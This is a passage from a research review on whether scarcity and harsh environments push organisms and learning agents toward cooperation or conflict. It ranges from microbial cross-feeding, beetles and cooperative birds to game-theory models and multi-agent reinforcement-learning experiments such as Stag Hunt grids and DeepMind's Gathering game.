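*Stress causes interspecific facilitation within a compost community* (Hesse, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence. The study measured interactions among ten kinds of bacteria from potting compost, with and without toxic copper. Copper shifted the interactions towards facilitation, which Harris and Bennett attribute to siderophores, metal-binding molecules that bacteria release. Bacteria use up resources making siderophores, which also protect neighbours that make none, so this case comes closer to cooperation in which the helper gives something up.

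### Microbes that feed each other

Food shortage can have a similar effect if each microbe produces something the other lacks. Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding*, used two engineered strains of yeast. One couldn't make the amino acid tryptophan but overproduced leucine, and the other couldn't make leucine but overproduced tryptophan. They diluted the cultures tenfold every day, so a strain had to double more than three times a day to persist. They varied how much of both amino acids they supplied.

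Their model describes the growth of one strain as follows:

dX/dt = rX × (Y + a)/(Y + a + κ) × (1 − X − Y) − δX

X and Y are the sizes of the two populations, as fractions of the largest total the flask can hold, and a is the supply of amino acids. The maximum growth rate is r, κ sets how quickly extra amino acids stop helping, and δ is the loss from dilution. The partner helps by adding to the amino acid supply (the first fraction) and competes by filling up the flask (the next bracket).

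The paper sets r at 1, κ at 0.12 and δ at 0.5. Suppose strain X is still rare and its partner, if present, fills 30% of the flask. With a supply of 0.1, strain X grows at a rate of 0.1/0.22 = 0.45 alone, which is less than the loss of 0.5, so it dies out. With its partner, it grows at (0.4/0.52) × 0.7 = 0.54 and survives. With a supply of 1, it grows at 0.89 alone but only 0.64 with its partner, because the partner's amino acids now add little and the partner still takes up space.

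The real yeast passed through the stages that the model predicted. Without added amino acids, both strains died. As the supply rose, the strains at first needed each other to survive, then no longer needed each other but still benefited. After that, one strain gained at the other's expense, then sharing the flask harmed both, and at the highest levels one strain was displacing the other.

*Quartet*, a 2026 method for separating the helpful and harmful parts of microbial interactions, offers one possible reason why competition matters so little when food is short. In the case it considers, amino acids limit growth in this experiment and each strain needs a different one, so the two strains have no scarce resource to compete for.

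However, richer food doesn't always produce conflict. In *A shared limiting resource leads to competitive exclusion in a cross-feeding system* (2019), Sarah Hammarlund, Jeremy Chacón and William Harcombe studied two bacteria that fed each other. When they supplied a nutrient that one species normally got from its partner, that species became a parasite only if both species also needed the resource that limited total growth. Otherwise it stopped depending on its partner. *Modeling microbial cross-feeding at intermediate scale portrays community dynamics and species coexistence* (2020) found that mutual benefit persisted over a broad range of supplies in a model of two bacteria that exchange amino acids.

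Researchers had engineered the yeast strains to produce their surplus, and the experiment did not test whether scarcity would lead such an exchange to evolve. The model of Hoek and colleagues suggests that scarcity might work against it. In the model, a strain that made both amino acids for itself took over when they were very scarce, and a strain that made neither took over when they were plentiful. The exchange resisted both strains only at intermediate supplies. So a poor environment can make partners more valuable to each other while favouring individuals that don't need a partner.

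Some bacteria change what they release under stress. *Stress-induced metabolic exchanges between complementary bacterial types underly a dynamic mechanism* (Amarnath, Narla and colleagues, 2023) describes sugar-eating bacteria that acidify their surroundings until they stop growing. These bacteria then release substances that feed a second type, which removes the acid so that both can grow again. Stress triggers this exchange, but a fixed metabolic response is enough to explain it, and no learning is involved.

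### Natural communities and other kingdoms

Evidence from microbes outside the laboratory gives less consistent support. *Absence of stress‐promoted facilitation coupled with a competition decrease in the microbiome* (2022) found that microbes in temporary salt lakes competed less under stress but did not help each other more. *Reconstruction of a Soil Microbial Network Induced by Stress Temperature* (Yang, Kato and colleagues, 2022) compared soil cultures kept at 30°C and 37°C and found that the groups present only in the hotter soil received more positive effects from others. Both studies had to infer interactions because the communities had too many species to grow in every combination.

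*A case for associational resistance* (Adams, Besozzi and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 1,662 studies, is the broadest comparison across forms of life. Bacteria fitted the stress-gradient hypothesis best. Plants also fitted it on average, but their estimate was close enough to zero to leave some doubt. In animals, fungi and Chromista (a group that includes kelp and diatoms), interactions instead became more negative under stress. The pooled effect for all organisms was −0.2 standard deviations, a small shift against the hypothesis.

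Harris and Bennett count only 185 papers on bacteria in this analysis, 11.1% of the total, and the search ended in 2019. Many of the studies were not designed to test the hypothesis. Adams and colleagues included them to reduce bias, and found that studies testing the hypothesis directly tended to support it more than the others.

Under stress, interactions between different species became slightly more positive (0.3), but those within a species became much more negative (−1.2). The gap was larger in deserts, at 2.8 between species and −3.5 within them. This difference may be the most relevant result for learning agents, because most agents in a simulation need the same things, as members of the same species usually do.

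The analysis compared organisms with and without stress, whereas the removal experiments on plants compared them with and without neighbours. A drop in growth in the analysis may partly reflect damage from the stress itself. Parasitism became much less harmful under stress (1.75) and mutualism much less helpful (−1.2), so in some cases stress may simply weaken the existing interaction.

### Burying beetles on a mountain

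Burying beetles raise their young on the carcass of a small animal, which they clean and bury before blowflies can take it over. In Taiwan, blowflies are a greater threat on the warm lower slopes than near the cool summits. *Climate-mediated cooperation promotes niche expansion in burying beetles* (Sun, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2014) used this difference to test when beetles benefit from working in a group.

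Researchers set up large and small groups of the burying beetle *Nicrophorus nepalensis* at different elevations. Large groups bred about equally well at all temperatures, while small groups did well only at intermediate ones. On the warm slopes, beetles in large groups worked together more on the carcass and fought less. The researchers also heated some carcasses to increase competition from flies, which helped separate the effect of temperature from other factors that change with altitude.

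The researchers chose the group sizes and changed the temperature, so the experiment gives good evidence that conditions alter the value of working together. It gives less evidence about the beetles' ability to learn, since an inherited rule such as "fight less when flies are present" could produce the same behaviour. The threat also came from flies competing for the same carcass, so a beetle that drove off its companions would have had less help against them. Not every kind of harshness makes companions useful in this way.

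### Helpers at the nest and the order of events

In cooperative breeding, which occurs in several hundred bird species, some adults help to raise young that aren't their own. *Temporal environmental variability drives the evolution of cooperative breeding in birds* (Rubenstein and Lovette, 2007) found that African starlings were more likely to breed this way in savannas, where rainfall is unpredictable, than in forests. *Environmental uncertainty and the global biogeography of cooperative breeding in birds* (Jetz and Rubenstein, 2011) found a link between cooperative breeding and variable rainfall in an analysis of most of the world's bird species. Helpers might keep a brood alive in a dry year when two parents alone would fail.

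But a map of living species can't show whether cooperation or the harsh climate came first. In *Cooperation facilitates the colonization of harsh environments*, Cornwallis, Botero and colleagues (2017) used the family tree of 4,707 species to estimate how and where their ancestors lived. They concluded that cooperative breeding was more likely to evolve in relatively cool places with predictable rain, and that cooperative breeders then spread into hot and unpredictable ones. On this account, cooperative species were better able to move into harsh climates, but those climates didn't create the cooperation.

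Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues (2017) offered a partial compromise in *Family living sets the stage for cooperative breeding and ecological resilience in birds*. Across 3,005 species, they separated staying with one's parents from the later step of helping them. Families tended to form in productive, seasonal environments, where parents lose less by letting grown offspring stay. Helping was linked to variable productivity. Hard years may therefore favour helping among birds that already live together, without causing solitary birds to form groups.

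González, Sheldon and Tobias (2013), in *Environmental stability and the evolution of cooperative breeding in hornbills*, found that cooperative breeding in these birds was associated with stable climates rather than variable ones.

Unlike a map, a family tree gives evidence about the order of events, but that evidence is still indirect. Researchers have to infer the behaviour and climate of extinct ancestors from their living descendants, and the answer depends on how they assume these traits change over time. They can't experimentally assign a climate to a lineage of birds, as the beetle researchers could to a carcass.

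### Hardship and collective action in people

Hardship can lead people to cooperate more, because pooling food protects a group against famine. It can also lead them to cooperate less, because someone who struggles to meet immediate needs may have little to spare for a project that won't bring benefits until later. Lettinga, Jacquet and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental adversity is associated with lower investment in collective actions*, tested the second idea with two large international surveys. They measured collective action by how much people volunteered and how often they took part in political activities such as signing petitions.

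The researchers also proposed a way adversity might reduce cooperation. According to life-history theory, people in dangerous or deprived conditions put more energy into early reproduction and less into staying healthy. The same focus on the present would discourage cooperation whose benefits come later. The researchers built a statistical model on half of the data from each survey and registered it before testing it on the other half.

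The figures below show how many standard deviations one quantity changes when another rises by one standard deviation:

| Link | Childhood adversity (17,087 people, Europe) | Low current income (10,617 people, worldwide) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversity to collective action, directly | −0.08 | 0.25, not significant |
| Adversity to favouring reproduction over health | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Favouring reproduction over health to collective action | −0.73 | −0.60 |

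The direct link was weak in the first survey and became positive (0.13) when the researchers filled in missing answers statistically. The indirect link was stronger, and multiplying its two steps gives about −0.21 for childhood adversity and −0.42 for low income.

These larger figures describe quantities that the model estimates from several answers. The raw correlations were small. Low income correlated at −0.13 with political action and −0.04 with volunteering. The measure of "favouring reproduction over health" also relied on self-reported health, and people may volunteer less simply because they are ill. The analysis covered only parents and left out help given to relatives and neighbours, which may matter more when money is short.

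The surveys also measured people's life histories more than their immediate situation. Someone whose parents struggled to pay the bills forty years ago may be comfortable today, and even current income doesn't show how people react in the week they run out of food. Lettinga and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause. They point to a natural experiment in which Cherokee households began receiving a share of a new casino's revenue. Children in those households became more agreeable, a trait that correlates with cooperation.

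Other evidence is mixed. Lettinga and colleagues report that questionnaires and field experiments usually link hardship to less cooperation, whereas laboratory games with money have found less cooperation, more cooperation or no difference. One well-known study found that poorer people gave more, but a larger preregistered replication did not confirm this.

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) came closer to testing scarcity itself in *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*. They compared herders in southern Namibia who depended on shared grazing land, some in an area where the soil produced less fodder. Each participant could pay a small amount to destroy a larger part of an anonymous partner's money, for no material gain. Herders from the area with scarcer grazing did so nearly twice as often.

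The herders didn't cause the difference in soil, so the comparison has some of the strength of an experiment. But the two areas may have differed in other ways, and the herders had lived with these conditions for years, so the result can't separate the effect of a present shortage from the effect of growing up with one. The game measured willingness to harm a stranger, and people who would do that might still work closely with their own families to survive a drought.

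## How harsher conditions change the game that learners face

Hardship can change whether cooperation is worthwhile without changing how willing anyone is to cooperate. These two effects are hard to separate in studies of people, but a mathematical model can change the payoffs while keeping the players the same. De Jaegher (2019) analysed such a model in *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* and found that harsher conditions can either help or hinder cooperation, depending on how much the partners give up to cooperate and how equal they are.

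The view that hardship encourages cooperation goes back at least to the Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin. According to biology's common-enemy hypothesis, animals cooperate because a predator or a harsh climate makes cooperation in each animal's own interest. The animals need not be related or remember past favours, so the hypothesis could also apply to simple learning agents.

### What a second cooperator adds

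Suppose two lions can each join a hunt or stay behind, and they share the catch equally either way. A lion's payoff is its share of the catch, minus c if it hunts. Hunting adds D0 to its share if its partner stays behind and D1 if its partner hunts, so the lion does better by hunting when the amount added is more than c.

In De Jaegher's model, adversity lowers D0 and raises D1. Larger prey can have this effect. A lion that attacks a buffalo alone will probably fail, so the first hunter adds little, but a second may make the hunt succeed. A drought that only halved every catch would not count as adversity in this sense, because the lions would need each other no more than before.

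In the simplest version, each lion gets V if both hunt, (1 − k)V if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The number k runs from 0.5 to 1 and measures how much the hunt depends on having both lions. The first hunter adds D0 = (1 − k)V to each lion's payoff, and the second adds D1 = kV. If V is 10, D0 and D1 are both 5 in mild conditions (k = 0.5), while D0 is 1 and D1 is 9 in harsh conditions (k = 0.9).

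| Cost of hunting | Mild (D0 = 5, D1 = 5) | Harsh (D0 = 1, D1 = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 6 | Neither hunts (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both hunt or neither does (Stag Hunt) |
| c = 3 | Both hunt (harmony) | Both hunt or neither does (Stag Hunt) |

Harsher conditions can mean a higher cost. In mild conditions, two lions that hunt together get 10 − 6 = 4 each, but a lion that stays behind while its partner hunts gets 5. Both therefore stay behind and get nothing. In harsh conditions, two hunters still get 4 each, but a lion that stays behind while its partner hunts gets only 1, so joint hunting becomes stable. De Jaegher calls this the common-enemy effect.

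When hunting costs 3, a lion in mild conditions gains 5 − 3 = 2 by hunting, whatever its partner does. Game theorists call this a harmony game because individual and common interests don't conflict. In harsh conditions, hunting alone adds 1 and costs 3, so a lion does better to stay behind if its partner does. With this change, called the deterrence effect, joint hunting remains stable but joint defection becomes stable too.

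Both effects turn the game into a Stag Hunt, where each player does best by making the same choice as its partner, so harshness alone doesn't determine whether the lions cooperate.

De Jaegher acknowledges that these predictions would be hard to test in the wild, because biologists would need to measure the cost of cooperating relative to its benefits. Larger prey might also be more dangerous to hunt, so cost and adversity would rise together. Without a measure of cost, the model can explain either an increase or a decrease in cooperation after the fact. Simulations avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the cost, the benefits and the adversity.

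### When one partner has more to gain

The effects reverse if the partners are unequal enough. Suppose a strong lion gets 80% of every catch and a weak one gets 20%, while the total stays the same as before. The strong lion has more reason to hunt alone, and the weak lion has less reason to join in. The outcome depends on what each adds to its own share:

| | Mild (k = 0.5) | Harsher (k = 0.8) | Harshest (k = 0.9) |
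|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lion's gain from hunting alone | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Weak lion's gain from joining in | 2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Outcome if hunting costs 6 | Strong lion hunts alone | Neither hunts | Neither hunts |
| Outcome if hunting costs 3 | Strong lion hunts alone | Both hunt | Both hunt or neither does |

In mild conditions, the strong lion hunts and the weak one freeloads, whether hunting costs 3 or 6. As conditions worsen, the strong lion achieves less alone. At a cost of 6, the strong lion gives up, and the weak one never has enough reason to help. At a cost of 3, the weak lion starts helping before the strong one gives up.

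When partners are equal, harshness could rescue demanding cooperation and endanger undemanding cooperation. When they are unequal, as here, harshness ends demanding cooperation and at first extends the undemanding kind. At the harshest level, the deterrence effect returns for undemanding hunting because the second hunter matters enough to outweigh the inequality. Experiments in which all agents have the same abilities and rewards can't show this reversal.

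### Which outcome learners reach

De Jaegher worked out which outcomes are stable in an evolving population. Where two outcomes are stable, learning agents may reach either one, depending on where they start. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, explain this with players who each expect their partner to cooperate with some probability p, and who adjust p after every round. In De Jaegher's terms, cooperating pays if

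pD1 + (1 − p)D0 > c

or, after rearranging, if p is greater than (c − D0) / (D1 − D0). In the harsh example with equal partners, p must exceed 5/8 = 0.625 if hunting costs 6, and 2/8 = 0.25 if it costs 3.

An independent learner has no explicit belief about its partner, but its estimates of each action's value reflect how often the partner has cooperated, so it faces much the same threshold. Untrained agents with two actions usually choose each about half the time. At p = 0.5, hunting adds 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 on average. That is less than 6 and more than 3, so the agents learn to defect at the higher cost and cooperate at the lower one.

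They would have done the same in mild conditions, where hunting also adds 5. In both cases, untrained agents behave as they did before the game changed.

Agents that have already learned in mild conditions are even less likely to change when conditions become harsh. At a cost of 6 they enter harsh conditions as defectors, with p far below 0.625, and at a cost of 3 they enter as cooperators, with p far above 0.25. Harsh conditions do make it harder for the cooperators to recover from mistakes. At a cost of 3, agents in mild conditions return to cooperating after any run of mistakes, but in harsh conditions a run that takes p below 0.25 can end cooperation until conditions improve.

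### Whether the stakes rise or fall

This result depends on D0 + D1 staying at 10, because at p = 0.5 cooperating adds half of that sum. The sum is what a player gets when both cooperate minus what it gets when neither does, before subtracting the cost. In the hunting example, the lions get either 10 each or nothing, however harsh the conditions, so the sum never changes.

If the prey also becomes half as nourishing, V falls to 5. With k still at 0.9, D0 is 0.5 and D1 is 4.5. If hunting takes 3 units of effort, it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.625, so untrained agents that would have cooperated in mild conditions now learn to defect. If hunting takes 6 units, even a joint hunt isn't worthwhile, and the common-enemy effect disappears.

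The sum can also rise. In a second version of De Jaegher's model, two players each guard one side of a shared territory against attacks that strike either side at random. A player that doesn't defend its side does no harm unless an attack happens to land there. With V = 10 and k = 0.75, the numbers are as follows:

| | One attack | Three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's benefit if neither defends | 2.5 | 0.6 |
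| D0 | 3.75 | 2.8 |
| D1 | 3.75 | 6.6 |
| D0 + D1 | 7.5 | 9.4 |

If defending reduces a player's reward by 4, neither player should defend against a single attack. Against three attacks, defending is worthwhile once p is above about 0.32, so untrained agents would learn to do it. The common enemy changes behaviour here because more attacks make joint defection much worse without changing the rewards of joint defence.

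Scarcity may not always discourage cooperation, and danger does not always encourage it. A meal may be worth more to a starving animal, which would raise V, although this doesn't apply to an agent that only counts points. And some dangers harm those who cooperate alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied one of these with policy-gradient agents, which adjust the probabilities of their actions directly instead of estimating values as Q-learning does. Two agents got 2 each for hunting a stag together and 1 for foraging, and the researchers varied the payoff for hunting alone. If a lone hunter gets 0, hunting is the better choice on average when p, the probability that the other agent hunts, is above 0.5. If a lone hunter loses 2, p must be above 0.75.

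The agents learned to hunt together less often as hunting alone became more dangerous. Peysakhovich and Lerer found the same general trend in more complex games, including one in which leaving plants to ripen was risky because the other agent might pick them first. So whether a hazard helps cooperation depends partly on which it harms more, joint defectors or lone cooperators.

### Random starts and random mistakes

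Not all agents start at 0.5. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) calculates what happens in a classic Stag Hunt if both players start with a random probability of hunting the stag and then follow the replicator equation. In this game, hunting the stag is the better choice if the other player is more than 2/3 likely to hunt it. About 26% of starting points lead to both players hunting the stag. Both players start above 2/3 in only 11% of cases, so more than half of the successes come from pairs in which one player started below the threshold.

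Where agents start can stop mattering in the long run if they occasionally make mistakes, because the mistakes eventually move them out of either outcome. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this in a two-stage Stag Hunt. Under log-linear learning, agents usually choose the better reply to what others are doing but sometimes err. The theory describes what happens as these errors become very rare. Over 100 runs, the agents increasingly settled on hunting hares, the safe but less rewarding outcome.

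Game theorists call such an outcome risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two choices, it is the one where both players make the choice that does better against a partner who cooperates half the time. In the harsh lion example, defection is risk-dominant if hunting costs 6, and cooperation is risk-dominant if it costs 3. Agents that make rare mistakes should therefore reach the same outcome as agents that start at p = 0.5. But this isn't true of every learning rule. In the same study, agents using a rule designed to find the best outcome for everyone settled on hunting stags.

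### Thresholds in larger groups

Harsh conditions may also raise the number of cooperators a group needs. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, considered groups of n players in which everyone receives a benefit of 1 if at least m of them cooperate, and nobody receives anything otherwise. Cooperating makes a difference only if exactly m − 1 of the other players cooperate. If each of them does so with probability p, the chance of this is

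C(n − 1, m − 1) × p^(m − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − m)

where C(n − 1, m − 1) is the number of ways to choose m − 1 players out of n − 1. Cooperating pays if this chance is greater than the cost. For a group of seven, the formula gives:

| Cooperators needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible chance of making a difference | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
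| Chance if the others cooperate half the time | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

If cooperating costs 0.35, cooperation can evolve when the group needs one, two, six or seven cooperators, but not when it needs three, four or five. A harsher environment that raised the requirement from four to seven would therefore allow cooperation to evolve. When a group needs everyone, each player's effort is decisive if the others cooperate.

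The second row is less encouraging for learning agents. If all seven must cooperate, an agent whose companions act at random makes a difference only once in 64 rounds. Cooperating doesn't pay until each of the others does so about 84% of the time, which untrained agents are unlikely to reach by chance. (The figure is equally low when one cooperator is enough, but then agents can simply cooperate less often until their efforts matter again.)

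De Jaegher notes that the advantage of high thresholds is greatest in small groups. But in some simulations where individuals interact mainly with their neighbours, cooperation was highest at intermediate thresholds, where cooperators gain most from being near one another.

### Hunters that can starve

In the games described so far, a player that earns nothing keeps playing. *Dying to cooperate* (Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page, 2021) added death by starvation. It placed 100 stag hunters and 100 hare hunters on a grid with 100 stags and 100 hares. Each hunter started with 20 units of energy and lost a fixed amount at every step. The researchers varied this loss from 0.02 to 0.12, with larger losses making the environment harsher, and varied a stag's value from one to five times that of a hare.

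Each hunter kept the same strategy for life, and its offspring inherited it. When two stag hunters met, they searched for a stag together. But when a stag hunter met a hare hunter, the stag hunter had to follow it, unable to eat, until the hare hunter caught a hare or one of them died.

Hare hunters had the advantage when the energy loss was 0.06 or less. From 0.07 to 0.09, stag hunters became more likely to survive, especially if stags were worth much more than hares. At 0.10, only stag hunters survived. Ibbotson and colleagues say this happened because hares no longer provided enough energy to live on and because stag hunters wasted less time in useless partnerships as hare hunters died out.

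Harshness therefore raised the chance of meeting a cooperator by killing the hunters that didn't cooperate. Nothing similar happens to learning agents that can't die, and the simulated hunters didn't learn. The result is good evidence for the common-enemy effect under selection, but weak evidence about learning.

In another set of simulations, a stag hunter could ask a partner what it intended to hunt, and leave if the answer was hares. Hare hunters then had no overall advantage even in mild conditions, and some stag hunters survived at the harshest level, 0.12. Harsh conditions mattered less for cooperation when stag hunters could avoid hare hunters.

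The researchers also asked 132 people, mostly women studying psychology or childhood studies at a British university, to play an online version in which they could switch strategies. The players made 3,098 decisions, and those with less energy were more likely to switch from hares to stags. Each extra unit of energy lowered the odds of a switch to stags by about 6% when energy drained slowly and by about 17% when it drained quickly. But the overall effect of harshness was tiny, explaining at most 1% of the variation in switching.

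It's not clear that the hungry players were choosing to cooperate. Their instructions said that a hare would provide 100 calories for certain, while a stag offered a 50% chance of 200. Both options average 100 calories, so someone who needed more than that to survive had good reason to gamble, with or without a partner. A better test of cooperation would make the stag's chances depend on another person's choice.

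### When joint hunting is hard to discover

Even when cooperation brings higher rewards, learners have to discover it. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built a Stag Hunt on a grid of 25 squares with two agents, a stag and two plants. Two agents that reached the stag together received a reward of 25 each, an agent that reached it alone lost 1, and a plant was worth 2. Each episode ended once both agents had received a reward.

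The researchers made eight versions of this world, which differed in whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag started in a fixed or random place, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random. In each version, they trained five pairs of independent learners for about four million steps. In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, the agents learned to pick plants and almost never hunted. In the other five versions, they learned a mixture of hunting and foraging.

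Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as the risk-dominant outcome, but the rewards don't fit the usual definition. If p is the probability that the partner hunts, hunting has the higher expected reward when 25p − (1 − p) > 2, or when p is above about 0.12. An agent that expects its partner to hunt half the time, which is the standard test for risk dominance, should therefore hunt.

Exploration is a better explanation. Hunting takes more than one action in this world, and the chance that an untrained agent hunts is not one half. If both agents wandered at random over the 25 squares, an agent that stepped on the stag would find its partner there only about once in 25 times. That makes p about 0.04, well below the threshold, so each agent learns early to avoid the stag.

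A further test supports this explanation. The researchers trained a single program to control both agents and maximise their combined reward, and it performed poorly in the same three versions. This program had no separate partner that might defect, so a lack of trust can't be the only problem. Training the independent learners for twelve times as long, with tuned settings, didn't help either.

Temporarily removing the reward for plants did help. Agents trained first in a world where only hunting earned a reward, with a small penalty for every step, kept hunting after the plants regained their value. Joint hunting had therefore been possible and stable in the original game. In the version where only the stag's movement was random, two of these hunters averaged a reward of about 15 each, compared with about 2 for two foragers.

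Peysakhovich and Lerer had seen a similar failure in their own grid world. When they made the stag run away, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they were unlikely to reach it together by chance.

Some harsh conditions could have the same effect as a stag that moves at random, though that isn't exactly a harsh condition itself. If prey is rare, untrained agents will have fewer accidental joint hunts to learn from. They may then cooperate less even if scarcity has made cooperation more worthwhile. An experimenter could check for this by also training agents that start out cooperating, as Yasir and colleagues did.

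### How the learning method affects the result

Different learning methods can produce different amounts of cooperation in the same game. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in a simple Stag Hunt from 441 starting points. Ordinary policy-gradient learners reached joint cooperation from 27.0% of these points, compared with 42.6% for learners that also accounted for how their own behaviour would change what their partner learned.

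All of the improvement came from anticipating the partner's learning, and most of it occurred near the boundary between the two outcomes, where a small change can alter the result. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rose from 8% to 37% of runs. The evidence from neural networks was much weaker. In a cooking game that requires coordination, most runs under every method earned no reward, and one method's apparent advantage came from a single lucky run.

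The speed of learning also matters. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an equilibrium labelled GT (apparently for "grim trigger", a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects). For a certain range of discount factors, between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting points lead to this equilibrium. With some payoffs, agents that gradually revise their estimates reach it from more starting points than agents that replace them at every update, provided the agents are patient and rarely explore.

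These differences between methods are large enough to hide the effect of harsher payoffs, or to be mistaken for it. Researchers therefore need to keep the learning method fixed when comparing mild and harsh conditions, and to repeat the comparison with other methods before drawing a general conclusion.

Learners may also respond to harshness more strongly than agents with fixed decision rules do. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* found that learning reduced cooperation in a strong dilemma but helped it in weak ones. The strong dilemma was a five-player public goods game in which each unit contributed returned only 0.6 to the contributor. One of the weak dilemmas required at least three contributors, and players who tried to contribute lost nothing if the group fell short.

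If harsher conditions turn a strong dilemma into a weak one, as in the common-enemy effect, learning might amplify the change. But a lone lion in De Jaegher's model still bears the cost of hunting, whereas the refund removes the risk that causes the deterrence effect. The simulated agents also shared one policy and pooled their experience, so they were not independent learners. Past rewards only slightly influenced their choices, so the result is limited evidence about agents that learn to pursue reward strongly.

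Finally, cooperation that seems settled may later break down. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies two independent Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so neither could reward or punish the other's past behaviour. In one run, one agent started out cooperating 90% of the time and the other 70%. They soon seemed to settle on mutual cooperation, but it broke down after about two million steps, and the agents eventually began to alternate between periods of more and less cooperation.

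The delay occurs because a Q-learner updates only the value of the action it just took. An agent that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it can take a very long time to learn that defecting yields a higher reward. The long cooperative phase appeared when the agents' initial estimates were low, but not when they were high. With a discount factor of 0, the agents instead settled into cooperating about 23% of the time.

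If researchers had stopped this run after a million steps, they would have reported stable cooperation in a game where defecting always gives a higher payoff. They could make the same mistake when comparing mild and harsh conditions. Harsher payoffs might only change how long a temporary phase lasts, but in a short experiment this would look like a change in what the agents finally learn.

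## Scarce resources and the option to attack

In a Stag Hunt, the worst thing an agent can do to its partner is fail to help. Animals that compete for food can also drive each other away or kill each other. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave learning agents a similar option in an apple-gathering game. Their experiment is the best-known evidence that artificial agents can learn to fight when resources are scarce.

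### The Gathering game

Gathering puts two agents on a small grid. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to get more apples later.

Both agents were Q-learners. They could step in four directions, turn left or right, fire, or stand still. Each game lasted 1,000 steps and training lasted 40 million, or about 40,000 games. The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play.

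Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always rose. The paper is inconsistent about whether either condition alone was enough, because in a figure caption the aggression is attributed to both together.

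Leibo and colleagues call the length of a removal the "conflict cost". It falls on the agent that gets hit, while the shooter loses only the time it spends aiming and firing. This makes it less surprising that a higher conflict cost led to more conflict. Other games penalize the shooter too. In Cleanup, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes it, firing a penalty beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

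### Why shooting a rival pays

A simplified example shows why an agent gains more from shooting a rival when apples are scarce and when the rival is removed for longer. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every five steps, or 0.2 per step, and two agents normally share the supply equally. Shooting a rival takes 10 steps, during which the shooter picks nothing.

| Apples supplied per step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
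|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter's usual share per step | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| What the shooter picks per step when alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Apples missed while shooting | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Extra apples if the rival is away for 25 steps | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Net result, 25 steps | +0.75 | +1.5 | −0.25 | −2 |
| Net result, 50 steps | +2 | +4 | +1 | −2 |

When the supply is 0.4, each agent already picks apples as fast as it can, so removing the other agent wastes time, no matter how long that agent stays away. Leibo and colleagues explain their most peaceful results the same way. At very high abundance, apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, and even the most patient agents did not learn to attack.

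When the apple supply is set to 0.3, shooting benefits an agent only if its rival stays away for long enough. At 0.2, shooting is beneficial whether the absence is short or long. The net benefit is smaller at 0.1 than at 0.2 because there are fewer apples to monopolise, although the gain is still the same multiple of what the agent gives up by shooting.

Patience matters because the shooter loses apples now and gains them later. With a supply of 0.2, a removal of 25 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the extra apples are worth about 2.0 when the agent starts to aim, and the missed apples about 1.0. With a discount factor of 0.9, these values fall to about 0.3 and 0.7, so the impatient agent does better to leave its rival alone.

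A Q-learner discovers the benefit of attacking by trial and error. It starts by acting at random and occasionally removes its rival by hitting it twice. It then picks more apples than usual, which raises its value estimates for situations in which the rival is absent. Later updates pass some of that value back to firing at a rival already hit once, and then to the earlier steps of turning and taking aim. If apples are plentiful, the rival's absence brings no extra apples, so there is no added value to pass back.

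### Estimating the payoffs

Leibo and colleagues had their peaceful and aggressive agents play each other in every pairing and averaged the rewards to find out what kind of dilemma Gathering was. They repeated this for each combination of regrowth time and removal time, so the same two groups of agents produced a separate payoff matrix for each world.

Some of these worlds weren't social dilemmas. Most of those that were had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which agents have reason to attack out of both greed and fear. The greed comes from being able to remove a peaceful agent and take all the apples. The fear comes from the risk of being peaceful when the other agent is aggressive, because the peaceful agent then never gets time alone with the apples. If both are aggressive, they tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone.

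*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives actual numbers for Harvest, a related game in which picking every apple in an area stops them from growing back:

| Harvest, two agents | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.3, 0.3 | −0.01, 0.9 |
| Defect | 0.9, −0.01 | 0.06, 0.06 |

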